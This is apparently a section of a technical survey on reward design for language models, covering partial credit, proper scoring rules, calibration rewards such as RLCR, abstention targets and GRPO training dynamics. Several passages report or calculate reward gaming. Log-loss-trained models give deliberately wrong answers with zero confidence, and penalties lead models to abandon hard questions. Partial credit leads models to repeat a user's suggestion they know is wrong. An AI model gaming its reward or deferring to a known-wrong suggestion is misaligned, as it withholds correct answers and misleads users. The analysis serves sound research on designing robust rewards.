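When answers lie on a scale, developers often give partial credit for close ones. This trains the model to report a summary of its beliefs other than the most likely answer.

If the reward falls by the same amount for every step of error, the best answer is the median, the point with at most half the probability on either side. Raising an answer from 2 to 3 reduces the error by one step if the truth is 3 or more and increases it by one step if the truth is 2 or less. The model should therefore raise its answer while more than half of the probability lies above it.

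If the reward falls with the square of the error, the best answer is the mean of the model's belief. The expected squared error equals the variance of that belief plus the squared distance between the answer and the mean, and the choice of answer affects only the second term. If the answer must be a whole number, the best one is the whole number nearest the mean.

The grading models that Whitehouse and colleagues trained received 0.5 for a grade one step from the right one. Suppose such a model gives the grades 1 to 5 probabilities of 0.35, 0.05, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.05. The expected rewards are:

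- grade 1: 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.375
- grade 2: 0.05 + 0.5 × (0.35 + 0.30) = 0.375
- grade 3: 0.30 + 0.5 × (0.05 + 0.25) = 0.45
- grade 4: 0.25 + 0.5 × (0.30 + 0.05) = 0.425
- grade 5: 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.175

Grade 3 earns the most, although grade 1 is more likely. Grade 1 is seven times as likely as grade 2, but the two earn the same because grade 2 has a probable grade on each side.

This reward doesn't always give the median either, since it pays the same for being two steps off as for being four steps off. The table compares this belief with another:

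| Belief over grades 1 to 5 | Exact match only | 0.5 for one step off | Linear credit | Squared-error credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.05, 0.30, 0.25, 0.05 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.40, 0.15, 0.10, 0.10, 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A model with the second belief could give a grade of 1, 2 or 3 depending on the reward, and each would be an equally honest answer to the question that reward scores. But if one grade has more than a 50% chance of being right, the half credit can't lead the model to choose a different one.

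Whether the credit is fair depends on how useful a near miss is to the person who uses the answer. If a grade one step off is half as useful as the right one and a grade further off is useless, the reward matches usefulness exactly, and grade 3 is the best answer under the first belief. The user should still know what the grade means, because it would be a mistake to read 3 as the most likely grade. A prompt that asks for the median or the mean removes the ambiguity.

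Whitehouse and colleagues measured how well the model's grades matched the human ones with macro-F1, which averages performance over the five grades and, unlike the partial-credit reward, gives no credit for near misses. Adding the half point to the binary reward changed macro-F1 only from 37.1 to 37.3, so it did not cause the loss of exact matches that the incentive alone would suggest. But the model got worse at picking the better of two texts, a choice they inferred from its two grades. The half point may have drawn both grades toward the middle of the scale, hiding small differences between the texts. Adding the bonus for ranking the texts correctly raised macro-F1 to 39.4.

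Closeness credit makes little sense for answers that have no real order. If a multiple-choice test gave half credit for choosing the letter next to the correct one, a model that couldn't tell which of A to D was right would average 0.375 by answering A and 0.5 by answering B, because B has two neighbours.

Numerical answers can have the same problem. Suppose a user asks a model which year a candidate won a US presidential election, and the model considers 1948 and 1952 equally likely. Under a squared-error reward, 1950 has the highest expected reward, even though there was no presidential election that year. The answer gets partial credit for being close, but it doesn't tell the user which election the candidate won.

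For quantities that can take any value, such as a length or a temperature, no reward can guarantee that the most likely value is the best answer. Gneiting attributes this result to Heinrich (2014). The usual substitute is to accept any answer within a tolerance. If the reward is 1 for an answer within 5 units of the truth and 0 otherwise, the best answer is the midpoint of the 10-unit range that contains the most probability. That midpoint may be unlikely if the belief has peaks near both ends of the range.

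### How exam scoring dealt with partial knowledge

Examiners faced a version of this problem decades before language models. A student who has ruled out two of four options knows more than one guessing among all four, but both may choose the same answer and get the same mark. Partial credit for some wrong answers would recognize part of that knowledge, but would also give students a reason to choose an answer they think less likely. Researchers in the 1950s and 1960s tried to solve this by changing what students report.

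One approach lets students mark more than one option. *Approval Voting and Incentives in Crowdsourcing* (2015), in which paid workers select every option they think could be correct, cites a 1956 study by Coombs and colleagues that found clear evidence of partial information behind multiple-choice answers. Scoring can reward students for marking options according to what they believe. Suppose a student gains 1 point for each wrong option crossed out and loses 3 for crossing out the right one. With four options, crossing out an option that has probability x of being right gains (1 − x) − 3x = 1 − 4x points on average. This is positive only when x is below 1/4, so the student should cross out exactly those options that seem less likely to be right than a random guess.

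A fuller approach is to have test-takers give a probability for every option. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti published a paper in 1965 on how well different response and scoring methods distinguish levels of partial knowledge on a test item. He also wrote to the statistician Herman Chernoff, suggesting that students state a probability for each choice. When Chernoff replied that third graders would find this difficult, de Finetti proposed giving them five gold stars to distribute among the answers.

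With the extra information, the Brier score needs only one question to distinguish a student who has narrowed four options to two from a student who knows nothing. It adds up the squared differences between each option's stated probability and its outcome, which is 1 if the option is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first student gives the two remaining options 0.5 each and gets a penalty of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, whichever of the two is right. The second student gives all four options 0.25 each and gets a penalty of 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, whatever the answer.

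In *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*, Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966) derived the necessary and sufficient condition for a scoring rule to be proper on a test question with two possible answers, and gave a method for generating a practically unlimited number of such rules. Suppose stating a probability c for an answer earns u(c) if the answer is right and v(c) if it is wrong. The central requirement is that a student whose true probability is x gains nothing on average by slightly changing the stated probability from x. This gives x·u′(x) + (1 − x)·v′(x) = 0, where u′ and v′ are the rates at which the two scores change.

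With more than two possible answers, there is less freedom in choosing the penalty. For example, the penalty could be the square of 1 minus the probability stated for the correct answer. With two answers, this rewards students for stating their true beliefs. But with three, a student who believes 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 would do better to state 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, which lowers the expected penalty from 0.406 to 0.400. The full Brier score avoids this by also counting the probabilities on the wrong answers.

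Their paper also addresses open questions, where the respondent has to supply both the answers and their probabilities. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, restate its solution for a language model, which lists several answers with a confidence in each and earns a fixed bonus if the correct one is on the list. They consider it the closest precursor of rewards that train a model both to be accurate and to state its confidence honestly.

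## Rewards that also score stated confidence or allow abstention

A binary reward doesn't distinguish a lucky guess from an answer the model is sure of. A model can show the difference by stating its confidence with its answer, declining to answer when it is too unsure, or dividing its probability among several answers. Developers can reward any of these, but some plausible reward formulas let a model score higher by giving a wrong answer on purpose.

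### Correctness minus the Brier score

Damani and colleagues proposed a reward called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model writes out its reasoning, gives an answer, analyses what might be wrong with that answer and states a confidence c between 0 and 1. The reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence, so a correct answer earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −c².

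If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence c, the expected reward is 2pc − c², which equals p² − (c − p)². For any answer, this is highest when c = p, so the model does best by stating its confidence accurately. The expected reward is then p², which is highest for the most likely answer. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.7 and answer B a probability of 0.2. The expected reward is 0.49 for answering A with confidence 0.7, 0.40 for answering A with confidence 1, and 0.04 for answering B with confidence 0.2.

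This result rules out one way to cheat. A model could get a perfect Brier score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence. Under RLCR that earns 0, while an honest attempt with any chance of being right earns more on average.

The theorem also covers other proper scoring rules. Suppose a correct answer earns λ, and the scoring rule subtracts a penalty that depends on the stated confidence c and on whether the answer is right. At low confidence, the penalty is larger for a right answer than for a wrong one, because the model should have been more confident. Giving the most likely answer remains the best choice as long as this difference never exceeds λ. For the Brier score, the difference is (1 − c)² − c² = 1 − 2c, which is at most 1, so λ = 1 is enough.

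To test the reward, Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have reason to doubt its answer. On test questions with all the necessary paragraphs, the RLCR model answered 62.1% correctly, against 63.0% for the model trained with a binary reward. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.03 for the RLCR model and 0.37 for the binary-reward model, and their AUROCs were 0.69 and 0.50. When the models were trained on mathematics problems, their accuracy was again almost the same, and the gap was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with the binary reward.

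The improvement carried over only partly to new material. On six datasets that the HotpotQA models had not trained on, the average gap was 0.21 with RLCR, 0.46 with the binary reward and 0.40 before any reinforcement learning. When the RLCR model answered the same unfamiliar question several times, its confidences in contradictory answers often added up to more than 1.

Most of the gain came from the reward, not from the written analysis. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's gap on HotpotQA was still only 0.09. Asking the binary-reward model to write one reduced its gap only to 0.34. A separate model trained to predict which of the binary-reward model's answers were right had a gap of 0.07 on HotpotQA. On mathematics, it separated right answers from wrong ones better than RLCR did, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. However, this approach requires training and running a second large model.

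### Why log loss can reward a deliberate mistake

Log loss, another proper scoring rule, gives a penalty of −ln c for a right answer with stated confidence c and −ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. The penalty for a wrong answer therefore grows without limit as c approaches 1. A forecaster has to predict a given event, but a language model also selects the answer to be scored, so it can avoid any penalty by giving an obviously wrong answer with a confidence of 0.

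If log loss replaces the Brier score in RLCR, an answer that has probability p of being correct and honestly states p as its confidence earns p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) on average. At p = 0.5, this is 0.5 for correctness minus a penalty of 0.69, or −0.19. At p = 0.6, it is −0.07. Writing nonsense with zero confidence earns exactly 0, so the honest answer earns more only when p is above about 0.65.

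Damani and colleagues demonstrated this with an artificial task. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also output −1 with zero confidence, although −1 was never correct. When the model was trained with log loss, it answered −1 almost every time and its accuracy fell to zero. It made real predictions when trained with the Brier score, and got 34.4% right.

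The same model did not collapse when trained with log loss on HotpotQA. It answered 59.5% of the test questions correctly, slightly fewer than with the Brier score. But those questions came with all the paragraphs needed to answer them, so the result is weak evidence about whether the model had stopped attempting harder ones.

### Which rewards can't be gamed

Tan and colleagues worked out a general condition. They let a correct answer earn f(c) and a wrong one g(c), where c is the stated confidence. The reward then has to meet three requirements:

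1. f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c at every confidence, where f′ and g′ are the rates at which the two rewards change. This is the equation for honest probabilities that Shuford, Albert and Massengill derived for exams, in a different form.
2. Neither side of that equation is ever positive. A higher stated confidence then never lowers the reward for a right answer and never raises the reward for a wrong one.
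3. As the confidence approaches zero, a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

The first two requirements make it best to state the true probability, and the third prevents deliberate mistakes. The expected reward for an honest answer is pf(p) + (1 − p)g(p). By the first requirement, its derivative with respect to p is f(p) − g(p). A better chance of being right therefore never lowers the expected reward if a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one with the same confidence. Since f never falls and g never rises as confidence increases, it is enough to check this condition at confidences near zero.

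If both sides of the equation in the first requirement are strictly negative, the true probability is the single best confidence to state. The binary reward meets all three requirements but does not meet this stricter condition, because it does not depend on the confidence the model states.

The table applies the conditions to rewards that Tan and colleagues tested. The last column gives the probability below which an honest answer earns less than a deliberately wrong answer stated with zero confidence.

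| Reward | Right answer | Wrong answer | Value of an honest answer | A mistake pays more below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 1 | 0 | p | Never |
| RLCR | 1 − (1 − c)² | −c² | p² | Never |
| Brier-log hybrid | c | c + ln(1 − c) | p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) | Never |
| RLCR with a doubled Brier penalty | 1 − 2(1 − c)² | −2c² | 2p² − p | 0.50 |
| Correctness plus log loss | 1 + ln c | ln(1 − c) | p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) | 0.65 |
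| Brier score alone | −(1 − c)² | −c² | −p(1 − p) | 1 |
| Log loss alone | ln c | ln(1 − c) | p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) | 1 |

They also designed two adjustable families of rewards that can't be gamed, which differ in whether overstating or understating confidence costs more.

### Where gaming appeared in training

Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with each reward on four datasets. With the Brier score or log loss alone, accuracy fell to almost zero on all of them. The rewards that combined correctness with too large a penalty had more varied effects. On a version of HotpotQA with two source paragraphs removed at random, the model gave up most on the hard questions:

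| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| RLCR with a doubled Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus log loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The doubled penalty reduced the number of correct answers by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. A model that exploits the reward this way often answers "Unknown" with zero confidence. This doesn't mislead the user, but the model fails to answer some questions it could have got right.

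On DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult mathematics problems, both rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero at every level of difficulty. This drop was larger than the incentive alone would suggest, since the doubled penalty still favors an honest answer when p is above 0.5. On BigMath, an easier set, the doubled penalty had almost no effect, even on hard problems that the model solved only a third of the time. The calculation shows when gaming the reward earns more than answering honestly, but not whether the model will learn to do so in training, and Tan and colleagues leave that question open.

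The rewards that can't be gamed mostly produced models about as accurate as those trained with the binary reward. But such a reward doesn't guarantee that training will go well. On DeepMath, the model trained with the Brier-log hybrid solved 33% of the easy problems, compared with 53% for the model trained with the binary reward.

Log loss can also be made safe by giving it less weight and limiting the confidences a model can state. Tan and colleagues multiplied it by about 0.19 and used a confidence scale that started at about 0.5%. Within that range, a better chance of being right always raises the expected reward, and they found no sign of reward gaming.

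### Abstaining below a stated target

A model can also express doubt by saying "I don't know". The scheme from Kalai and colleagues described earlier penalizes mistakes by t/(1 − t), so answering is worthwhile only when p is above the target t. The penalty is 1 for a target of 0.5 and 3 for a target of 0.75, although the paper prints 2 for the second.

Kalai and colleagues put the confidence target in the prompt because a model that doesn't know the penalty for wrong answers has to guess how cautious to be. No single policy is best for every hidden penalty, but one model can follow whatever target the prompt states. They call this behavioral calibration, and a tester can check it by comparing accuracy and error rates at different targets. The model doesn't have to state its confidence as a number, which avoids replies such as "I'm 1/365 certain" about someone's birthday. They also reviewed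 ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit.

Wu and colleagues had earlier tried to train one model to follow different confidence targets, but it made errors at much the same rate whatever target the prompt stated. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced this failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of a group's rewards. In a group of eight with two correct answers and six wrong ones, this division gives each correct answer an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, whether the penalty for a mistake is 1 or 9. The size of the penalty can affect the advantages only when a group contains correct answers, mistakes and abstentions. Such groups were rare and became rarer during training.

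He and colleagues removed the division, but prompts with high targets could then dominate training, because the penalty for a mistake grows without limit as the target t approaches 1. They therefore multiplied all three rewards by (1 − t)ᵇ, which leaves the best decision unchanged, and raised b from 0 to 1 during training. By the end, a correct answer earned 1 − t, a mistake −t and an abstention 0.

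With these changes, a 4-billion-parameter model learned to follow the target. Across eight benchmarks, raising the target from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the abstention rate from about 19% to 49% and accuracy on the questions it answered from about 68% to 81%. When He and colleagues restored the division, the model again behaved almost identically at every target. Doubling the group size to 16 while keeping the division didn't help.

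The model followed the target more closely on some subjects than on others. Its accuracy was 81% when the requested accuracy was 90%, and on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of obscure factual questions, it fell short of the target by an average of 38 percentage points. The model could adjust its caution, but there were many facts it didn't realize it didn't know.

### Averaging over targets recovers RLCR

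He and colleagues also proved that stating a confidence is closely related to following targets. Suppose a model states a confidence c, and an outside rule accepts its answer whenever c is at least the target t. Let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If an accepted answer earns 1 − t when right and −t when wrong, and a rejected answer earns 0, the score is y − t at every target up to c and 0 at every higher target.

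Integrating this score over all targets from 0 to 1 gives cy − c²/2. The RLCR reward is y − (c − y)². Because y is either 0 or 1, y² equals y, and the reward simplifies to 2cy − c², which is twice the integrated score. Stating a confidence of 0.7 is therefore like agreeing to answer at every target up to 0.7 and to abstain at every higher one.

Tan and colleagues proved a more general version, in which some targets count more than others. Every reward that meets their three requirements is a weighted combination of the Kalai rewards at different targets, plus a fixed amount for a right answer and an equal or smaller fixed amount for a wrong one. Equal weights give the Brier-log hybrid. Weighting each target t by 2(1 − t) gives RLCR and reduces the influence of high targets, which have large penalties.

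In practice, the two methods performed similarly. He et al. applied the outside rule to an RLCR model and scored both models with the rewards 1 − t, −t and 0. RLCR averaged 0.235 and their method 0.214 at 4 billion parameters, compared with 0.236 and 0.261 at 30 billion. They trained each model only once, so these differences may not be reliable. The RLCR model stated its confidence only in steps of 0.1, while theirs responded to changes in the target as small as 0.01.

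### When a system acts on the stated confidence

An agent's stated confidence can determine whether it runs a command or asks a person first. If the developer rewards only the result and always uses the same confidence threshold for acting, the agent has no reason to state an exact number. With a threshold of 0.7, stating 0.71 or 0.99 leads to the same action and earns the same reward.

Damani and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained a model with a fixed reward of 0.5 for abstaining. When they later asked the model for its confidence on HotpotQA, its answers differed from its accuracy by 0.31 on average, compared with 0.03 for a model trained with RLCR. The fixed reward had taught the model only to judge whether its chance of being right was above or below 0.5.

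The link between targets and RLCR suggests a remedy. The developer can draw the threshold t at random after the agent states its confidence, and let the agent act only if that confidence is at least t. If acting earns 1 − t on success and −t on failure, the agent's average reward is half the RLCR reward, so the agent does best by stating its true probability of success. If the agent knew the threshold in advance, it could again state any number on the right side of it.

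### The policy's own probabilities

A reward can also train the policy's own probabilities to match the model's beliefs. One such reward scores a correct answer 1 and a wrong answer 0, then subtracts the policy's probability of giving that answer. If the policy answers A in 80% of its samples, A earns 0.2 if it is correct and −0.8 if it is wrong. A correct answer that the policy gives only 10% of the time earns 0.9.

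On average, training on this reward changes the policy in the same direction as reducing its Brier score. Let π(a) be the probability that the policy gives answer a, and let y(a) be 1 if a is correct and 0 otherwise. Averaged over the policy's answers, the update is the sum over all a of (y(a) − π(a)) times the gradient of π(a). The Brier score is the sum of (π(a) − y(a))², and its gradient is −2 times that update. The policy therefore settles where each answer's probability equals its chance of being right.

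This works only if training treats the subtracted probability as a fixed number, as policy-gradient methods normally do with rewards. If training instead maximized the average reward directly, a policy with two options and a belief of 0.8 in A would answer A only 65% of the time.

The resulting policy is calibrated, but its sampled answers are less accurate than its most probable ones. If it gives four options probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, a random sample is right 36% of the time, while the most probable answer is right 50% of the time. The developer can recover the difference by using the most probable answer instead of sampling.

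The method suits models that choose directly from a short list. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) describe such a model in *Narrow Decision Models*. It is small and decides, for example, which unit of a public legal office should handle a court communication. When the correct choices are known, they train it directly on a proper scoring rule. They say this reaches the same optimum as reinforcement learning with a calibration reward, without the noise from sampling.

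A model that reasons before answering is harder to treat this way, because the probability of an answer is spread over every line of reasoning that could lead to it. Once the model has written its reasoning, it has usually committed to an answer. Damani and colleagues measured the probability of the answer's words at that point and found an average gap of 0.36 between that probability and accuracy.

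### Several answers with a confidence in each

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) ext ​ended RLCR by having a reasoning model give K different answers and state a confidence in each. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average Brier score of the K confidences. An answer with probability p adds p − p(1 − p)/K to the expected reward if the model states p as its confidence. This amount rises with p, so the model maximizes its expected reward by listing the K most likely answers.

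On DDXPlus, a medical dataset in which several diagnoses can be acceptable, the model listed three diagnoses, of which an average of 0.77 were correct. Three separate samples from a model trained with ordinary RLCR contained an average of 0.65 correct diagnoses and used more than twice as much text. On programming tasks, the first model averaged 1.38 correct programs out of three, and the ordinary RLCR model averaged 0.89.

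Giving a wider range of answers sometimes made the first one less accurate. On DDXPlus, the first diagnosis was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single answer from the ordinary RLCR model. The reward doesn't depend on the order of the answers, so it doesn't train the model to put the best one first. On the programming tasks, however, the first program was right 48% of the time, compared with 27% for ordinary RLCR.

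### Adding credit for a suggested answer

Tan and colleagues assume that every answer is either completely right or completely wrong and leave partial credit to future work. The results below are calculations from the reward formulas, not published findings or training results.

Suppose a user suggests C, and the model assigns probabilities of 0.6 to A, 0.2 each to B and D, and 0 to C. The developer gives a reward of α = 0.5 for repeating the suggestion. With the binary reward, answering A gives the highest expected reward, 0.6.

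With RLCR, the model does best to answer C. Its own answer has an expected reward of p², here 0.36, because the Brier score penalizes its uncertainty. The model knows C is wrong, so it can answer C with zero confidence, incur no Brier penalty, and receive the full 0.5. Deferring gives a higher reward whenever p² is below α, so the cutoff for p rises from α to √α, or from 0.50 to 0.71 in this case.

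Smaller credits can also lead the model to defer to a suggestion. On a four-option question where the suggestion is known to be wrong, the limit below which the credit never does this falls from 1/3 to its square, 1/9.

If the suggestion has probability q of being right, its expected reward under RLCR is q² + α(1 − q). In the earlier example with p = 0.5 and q = 0.3, the honest answer earns more only if α is below about 0.23, compared with 0.29 under the binary reward.

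RLCR has one advantage here, which is that the model truthfully states that it has no confidence in the wrong answer it repeats. The number warns users who see it, and a system that accepts only confident answers will reject the answer. A developer can also look for answers that match the user's suggestion but have almost no stated confidence. None of this helps if the product shows users only the answer.

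The warning also depends on scoring confidence against the true outcome. If the developer treats the suggested answer as half right and computes the Brier score against 0.5, the model scores best by stating 50% confidence in an answer it knows is wrong. Giving the Brier score less weight is safer. Reducing the weight from 1 to 0.2 lowers the cutoff at α = 0.5 from 0.71 to 0.55, although the cutoff can't fall below α.

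When the model can abstain, the result depends on how the developer combines the credit with the penalty for mistakes. If the suggested answer earns α instead of the penalty, giving it always beats saying "I don't know", which earns 0. The model's own answer earns (p − t)/(1 − t) on average, so the suggested answer is the best choice whenever p is below t + α(1 − t). In the example with a target of 0.5, answering A earns 0.2, "I don't know" earns 0 and answering C earns 0.5 on average.

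| α | Binary reward | RLCR | Target of 0.5 | Target of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

A stricter target therefore makes the model defer to the user more often. The penalty was meant to make the model say "I don't know" when it is unsure, but the model repeats the user's mistake without warning instead.

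Adding the credit to the penalty, instead of replacing the penalty with it, largely solves this problem. The suggested answer then earns α − t/(1 − t), which is below zero whenever t is above α/(1 + α). At α = 0.5, any target t above 1/3 makes "I don't know" score better than repeating a suggestion the model knows is wrong.

The reward based on the policy's own probabilities fails differently. In the example, training would converge to a policy that answers A 47.5% of the time, C 37.5%, and B and D 7.5% each. A is still the most frequent answer, as it is whenever p is above α. But the policy's probabilities also serve as its confidence, so the credit makes the model appear 37.5% confident in an answer it can identify as wrong.

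The credit does less damage when the model gives a list, because the suggestion can take only one place. With three places and the same beliefs, the best list under the reward of Puri and colleagues contains A, either B or D, and C, which gets zero confidence. The model's own answer stays on the list, and C replaces one of the less likely answers.

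## How training pulls a model toward half-rewarded answers

A model may not learn the policy that earns the most reward on average. GRPO compares only the answers the model samples and reinforces those that beat their group's average, so a half-rewarded answer can gain probability even when a better one exists. If the model comes to give the half-rewarded answer almost every time, it will rarely sample a better one for GRPO to reinforce.

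### A group of eight answers

Suppose a user wrongly suggests C, the partial credit α for C is 0.5, and a group of eight samples contains two correct answers, three Cs and three other wrong answers. The rewards add up to 3.5, so the average is 0.4375. A correct answer is 0.5625 above the average, C is 0.0625 above it, and the other wrong answers are 0.4375 below it. Training makes C slightly more likely, even though correct answers in the same group earned twice as much.

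The table shows how this changes with the composition of the group. The advantages are those before GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

| Correct | Suggested | Other wrong | Average reward | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of the suggested answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.31 | −0.19 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.56 | 0.44 | −0.06 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
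| 0 | 3 | 5 | 0.19 | None sampled | 0.31 |
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 0.50 | None sampled | 0 |

Let s be the share of samples that are C, and x the share of the remaining samples that are correct. The average reward is αs + x(1 − s). C gains when this average is below α, which happens exactly when x is below α. In the first example, two of the five remaining samples are correct, so x is 0.4, which is below α, and C gains.

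This is close to the earlier cutoff, where deferring to a suggestion known to be wrong earns more if p is below α. But p is the chance that the model's best answer is right, while x is the accuracy of everything else it samples. Suppose a model gives A a 0.6 chance of being right and B and D 0.2 each. Always answering A would earn 0.6 on average, more than the 0.5 for C. But if the model samples A, B and D in proportion to those chances, it is right only 44% of the time when it doesn't say C. Over many such questions, early training would make C more likely, even though A has the highest expected reward. C would start to become less likely only once the model sampled A often enough to be right more than half the time when it doesn't say C.

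When a group has no correct sample, as in the earlier example with three Cs and five Bs, training reinforces only C. Its advantage is then five times as large as in the group with two correct answers. Making α small doesn't help much, because dividing by the standard deviation gives C the same advantage whatever the size of the credit.

Other secondary rewards cause the same problem. *EFRame* (2025) describes groups in which every answer is wrong and a small reward for brevity determines the update, so training reinforces wrong answers for being short. For this reason, its experiments use binary rewards wherever possible.

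In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose a floor under the group average. If the average is lower than the minimum reward for a correct answer, their method subtracts that minimum instead. In the first group of eight, the correct answers would have an advantage of 0, C would have −0.5 and the other wrong answers −1. They tested the method by training an 8-billion-parameter model to judge solutions to mathematics and coding problems. Models trained on code with the floor did better on mathematics than models trained on code with ordinary GRPO, and models trained on mathematics with the floor did better on code.

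Even with the floor, C can become more likely if training pushes the other wrong answers down harder, because an answer's probability depends on how its score changes relative to the others. For a policy with a separate adjustable score for each answer, the two methods give exactly the same update when the shares in the group match the policy's probabilities, so the floor makes a difference only when chance causes a mismatch.

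### Why common answers gain fastest

Shang and colleagues studied this process in a simplified policy that answers a single prompt. Each possible answer has a score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score, an arrangement called a softmax. Training follows the exact gradient of the average reward in very small steps. When the answers have no features in common, the score of answer a changes at the rate

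π(a) × (reward of a − average reward),

where π(a) is the current probability of a. The expression in brackets is the advantage. The probability in front of it means that a common answer with a small advantage can gain faster than a rare answer with a large one.

In the simulation, the best answer earned 1, a middling answer earned 0.8 and three bad answers earned −1. In the hardest version, the best answer started with a probability of 0.05 and the middling one with 0.5, and the bad answers split the rest equally. The average reward is then 0, so each answer's score changes at a rate equal to its probability times its reward. That rate is 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 for the best answer and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for the middling one. Because the middling answer's score rises eight times as fast, the best answer's probability falls at first.

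The simulated policy concentrated on the middling answer for a long time before moving to the best one. The delay was shorter when the best answer started with a probability of 0.10 or 0.15. When Shang and colleagues lowered the middling answer's reward to −1, the policy moved directly to the best answer. They saw similar results when they estimated the gradient from sampled answers.

The best answer had the highest reward throughout, so the delay came entirely from the path training took. A wrong answer with partial credit can cause the same delay if its credit is above the policy's average reward and the model gives it more often than the correct answer.

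### How long the delay can last

Shang and colleagues proved that giving a middling answer partial credit can keep a model from learning the best answer for an arbitrarily long time if the best answer starts out unlikely enough. Let π₀ be the best answer's starting probability. As π₀ approaches zero, the time needed to get close to the highest reward grows at least as fast as π₀ to the power −14/13 if the middling answer earns a middling reward, but no faster than 1/π₀ if it earns the lowest reward.

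In the proof, the best answer's probability falls until the middling answer has almost all the probability. By then the updates are tiny because nearly every sampled answer earns the same reward. GRPO has the same problem. If a model answers C 99% of the time, about 92% of its groups of eight contain only Cs. Every reward in such a group is 0.5, so every advantage is 0.

The theorem is better evidence that the delay can happen than of how large it will be in practice. The two powers are so close that π₀ would have to be about 8,000 times smaller to double the ratio between the two bounds. The theorem also requires extreme starting probabilities. For rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, the best answer has to start with a probability below one in 100,000 and the middling answer at 95% or more. Training still stalled in the simulations, which started from much less extreme probabilities, so the problem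 also occurs outside the cases the theorem covers.

The result also complicates the usual argument for partial credit, that it creates differences between rewards when nearly every attempt fails. In the theorem's setting, rewarding the middling answer makes the initial rewards more varied, but it still slows learning because the variation disappears once the policy settles on that answer.

### What a cue changes

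Partial credit has little effect on an answer that the model almost never gives. Shang and colleagues proved that changing the rewards of sufficiently rare answers barely affects the policy over a limited period of training, although the answers have to be rarer if training lasts longer. Credit below the policy's initial average reward is also usually harmless, because training makes an answer with that reward less likely.

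A user's suggestion can remove the first protection by making the suggested answer common from the start. In the models that Guo and colleagues tested, hints generally raised the probability of the suggested answer.

Suppose that A is correct, α is 0.5, and without a cue the model answers A 10% of the time and C 5%. With the cue, it answers C 40% of the time and its other answers shrink in proportion, so A falls to 6.3%. The softmax formula gives these rates:

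| | Probability of A | Probability of C | Average reward | Rate for A's score | Rate for C's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the cue | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.088 | 0.019 |
| With the cue | 0.063 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.047 | 0.095 |

The comparison assumes that C earns the credit in both cases. Without the cue, A's score rises more than four times as fast as C's. With the cue, C's score rises twice as fast as A's, even though the rewards are the same.

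The imbalance is worse when the reward also depends on how common an answer is. *TRUER* (2026) considers training without known answers, where the most common answer in a group of samples counts as correct. If 18 of 32 samples share a wrong answer and 10 are correct, each of the 18 earns a reward of 1 and each of the 10 earns 0. The update makes the wrong answer more common, so it is more likely to be counted as correct again.

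### When a wrong answer leads toward the right one

The simple formula assumes that raising one answer's score leaves the others unchanged. In a language model, answers share features, so training on one can change another's score. Shang and colleagues represented each answer as a list of numbers and measured the similarity of two answers by their inner product. It is positive when the lists point in broadly the same direction and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions.

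The delay is longer when the middling and best answers have a negative inner product, because every step toward the middling answer then lowers the best answer's score. From some starting points, the policy never gets more than the middling reward, even though other weights would make it give the best answer almost every time.

When the inner product is positive, learning the middling answer can also make the best one more likely. Shang and colleagues identified conditions under which the middling reward then causes no serious delay. If the two answers are similar enough, partial credit may even be necessary, because giving the middling answer a low reward makes both answers less likely, and the policy never gets close to the best one.

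This may help explain why partial credit suits some tasks better than others. A program that fails one test may need only a small correction, so learning to write it could also make the correct program more likely. Copying a user's answer doesn't require solving the problem, so there is less reason to expect that learning to copy would lead to the right answer. This explanation extrapolates from the theory, because the similarity that matters depends on the model's internal features and is hard to judge from the text.

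### Half a point for each of two instructions

In their experiment with two instructions, Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, for 1,000 steps on 4,000 prompts, adding the same pair of instructions to each. They used 96 samples per prompt and no KL penalty. They compared the partial reward of 0.5 for each instruction followed with an all-or-nothing reward of 1 for following both and 0 otherwise.

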